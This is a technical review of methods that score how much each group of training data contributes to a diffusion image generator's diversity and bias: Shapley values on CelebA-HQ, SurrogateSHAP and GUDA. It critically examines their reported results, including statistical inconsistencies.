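The contributors were 50 celebrities whom Lin and colleagues picked at random from those with at least 15 photographs in their copy of CelebA-HQ, which gave 895 images in total. They trained a latent diffusion model on all 895 images, generated 1,024 faces and sorted these into 20 clusters by visual similarity. For every other model, they generated another 1,024 faces, assigned each to one of the same clusters and computed the entropy of the clusters' shares of the faces.

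This is equivalent to the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, which equals ln 20 minus the entropy, so higher entropy means a more even spread over the clusters.

To test the scores, they trained models from scratch on random subsets of the celebrities, 100 subsets of each size. They added up the scores of the celebrities in each subset and checked whether higher totals went with higher entropy. The table gives the rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance.

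| Scoring method | A quarter of the celebrities | Half | Three quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley, sparsified fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Shapley, full retraining | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Closest pixel match to generated images | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Effect of removing one celebrity | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

A correlation of 0.26 is low. If both quantities follow bell curves, using the scores to choose the more diverse of two models would be right about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation was about 0.61 on the study's two other datasets, where the property was a measure of image quality.

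For subsets of half the celebrities or more, scores from full retraining did only slightly better than scores from the shortcut, so the shortcut isn't the main problem there. Testing more subsets didn't steadily improve the results either. One likely reason for the problem is that a group's diversity isn't the sum of each person's contribution. In the three-person example, the scores of A and B total 0.193, but a model trained on those two alone would have an entropy of 0.

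On CelebA-HQ, Lin and colleagues' method beat the alternatives only for subsets of half the celebrities, although they write that it did so consistently. For the other two subset sizes, a simpler method scored higher, but by less than the margin of error. Comparing pixels, which requires no retraining, did nearly as well throughout.

### Removing high and low scorers

The scores look more useful for choosing between extremes. Lin and colleagues retrained the model once without the 20 highest-scoring celebrities and once without the 20 lowest-scoring ones.

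| Scoring method | Entropy change, 20 highest removed | Entropy change, 20 lowest removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley, sparsified fine-tuning | −7.8% | +20.0% |
| Closest pixel match | −6.6% | +8.9% |
| Renormalised influence | +0.2% | +6.0% |

Renormalised influence estimates each photograph's effect from the model's gradients. If the original entropy was 2.4 nats, out of a maximum of 3.0, the changes in the first row would be equivalent to going from 11 equally common clusters to 9 or to 18. Chance variation in a sample of 1,024 images would typically move the entropy by only about 0.03 nats, far less than either change, though retraining could move it more.

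Removing the lowest scorers raised diversity under all three methods, even the one where removing the highest scorers made no difference. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on fewer photographs, regardless of who is in them. A comparison with 20 celebrities removed at random would settle this. Lin and colleagues had already trained 100 models on random subsets of each size, but don't report those models' average entropy. The two Shapley-based sets can still be compared fairly because each kept 30 celebrities, and their results differed by almost 28 percentage points.

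The researchers observe that the highest-scoring celebrities were demographically diverse and tended to fall outside the largest clusters. They do not report counts of the generated faces by gender, age, skin tone or hair colour, or any measure of image quality for CelebA-HQ after removal. Distorted faces could fall into rare clusters and raise the entropy. With so few photographs, the generator could also copy its training images.

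### SurrogateSHAP

*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining the model for each subset of contributors. The method works on models that take prompts, where each contributor has a label such as a brand or an artist's name. To imitate a model trained on only some of the contributors, it generates images with the full model from those contributors' prompts, in proportion to how much data each supplied. This assumes that a contributor's images would look much the same if the other contributors' data had never been in the training set. A much smaller model, built from decision trees, learns to predict the property from the list of contributors, and the method then calculates exact Shapley values for this tree model.

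How well the imitation works depends on the property being measured. For FID on small pictures of animals and objects, its ranking of subsets nearly matched the ranking from retraining, with a correlation of 0.98. For the diversity of fashion product pictures, the correlation was 0.50.

Lu and colleagues used fashion data containing 4,468 images from 100 brands, and measured diversity by how much random pairs of generated images differed in structure. They removed brands according to their scores, retrained the model, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

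| Brands removed | Diversity change, lowest-scoring removed | Diversity change, highest-scoring removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | +9.4% | −16.1% |
| 10% | +5.2% | −17.5% |
| 15% | +12.8% | −7.1% |
| 20% | +7.5% | −0.6% |
| 30% | +7.2% | −11.2% |

All the changes are in the expected direction, but their sizes are erratic. Removing the top 10 percent of brands had a large effect, while removing the top 20 percent had almost none. Results typically varied by 2 to 8 points between seeds.

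On a set of 20 image classes, Lu and colleagues' FID results don't support their conclusion that their method can prune data without harming what the model produces. Removing the single lowest-scoring class worsened FID by 12 percent, and removing the lowest eight worsened it by 54 percent. For the fashion pictures, they ranked brands separately for diversity and for image quality, so the quality results don't apply to the sets pruned for diversity.

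The fashion experiment can't be used to measure demographic effects, because the researchers had removed every image with a human face. Their study of skin images from ten hospitals is more relevant. A model trained on these images had learned a false link between sex and melanoma. When classifiers labelled its output for sex and melanoma, the two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.21. SurrogateSHAP traced most of this to one hospital, whose images often showed body hair, which is associated with male patients. Retraining without that hospital reportedly reduced the correlation to 0.0005. Removing the hospital whose own labels had the strongest link between sex and melanoma only reduced it to 0.11.

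If that result is right, it is good evidence for measuring the output, since choosing by the labels would have removed the wrong hospital's images. But the paper gives a p-value of 0.00039 for the correlation of 0.0005, which would require about 50 million images, so one of the numbers must be wrong. If it is the correlation, the sample sizes implied by the other results suggest a true value of roughly 0.12 to 0.15, no better than removing the other hospital's images. The sex classifier was also fairly weak. Even if the result is correct, it concerns the link between sex and diagnosis, not how many women and men the model depicts.

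### GUDA

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, ask which group of training images contributed most to one particular generated image. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without each group in turn. GUDA approximates this with machine unlearning, which trains the finished model a little further so that it behaves as if it had never seen the group. The score for group k and image x is

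score = ELBO(x, full model) − ELBO(x, model without k)

ELBO is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to an image. A high score means that the model fits the image much worse without the group.

Murata and colleagues compared GUDA's rankings with those from models retrained with one group left out at a time. On CIFAR-10, GUDA's top class matched the one from retraining for 72.7 percent of generated images, compared with 66.2 percent for visual similarity. GUDA took about two hours, while retraining took 208 hours. For 16 painting styles, GUDA's top style matched for 45.6 percent of images, compared with 33.8 percent for visual similarity. Below the top few places, the rankings matched poorly, with average correlations of about 0.25 in both experiments.

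These experiments removed groups to test the scores, and the researchers did not measure how removal changed the model's overall diversity, image quality or demographic mix. They write that applying the method to demographic groups would need careful thought about fairness. To see the effect of deleting one group, an experimenter could generate faces from each unlearned model and count how many belong to each demographic group. Because this test removes one group at a time, it would miss overlaps between groups. In the three-person example, the results would favour deleting both A and B.

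### Would this help to rebalance a face generator?

These methods are attractive because they can target the generator's output. Briq and colleagues' generator produced 55 percent women after training on equal numbers of women and men, and a method that uses only training shares cannot detect this imbalance. Shapley values can be calculated for any number computed from generated images, including the KL divergence between their gender distribution and a uniform one.

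Nobody has tried that with faces, and an even spread over clusters is a poor substitute. If 13 of Lin and colleagues' 20 clusters contained only women and the other seven only men, a perfect entropy score would mean that 65 percent of the images showed women. The clusters also come from the original model's output, so there is no separate cluster for a kind of face that model never generated. Balanced clustering has a similar weakness, but choosing images that way requires no retraining.

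It would take less computation to sort the training photographs into the 20 clusters and remove the celebrities who make the distribution least even. Lin and colleagues didn't include this method in their comparisons. If it predicted diversity as well as Shapley values do, the retraining would be unnecessary.

Computing time is another obstacle. CelebA-HQ contains 6,217 people. Testing ten subsets per person, as in the 50-celebrity experiment, would take about four months on eight GPUs, even if each subset still took only 23 minutes. Grouping people would reduce this time, but the experimenter would have to choose the groups. Where gender labels exist, deleting by label is far simpler, and its effect on image quality has at least been measured.
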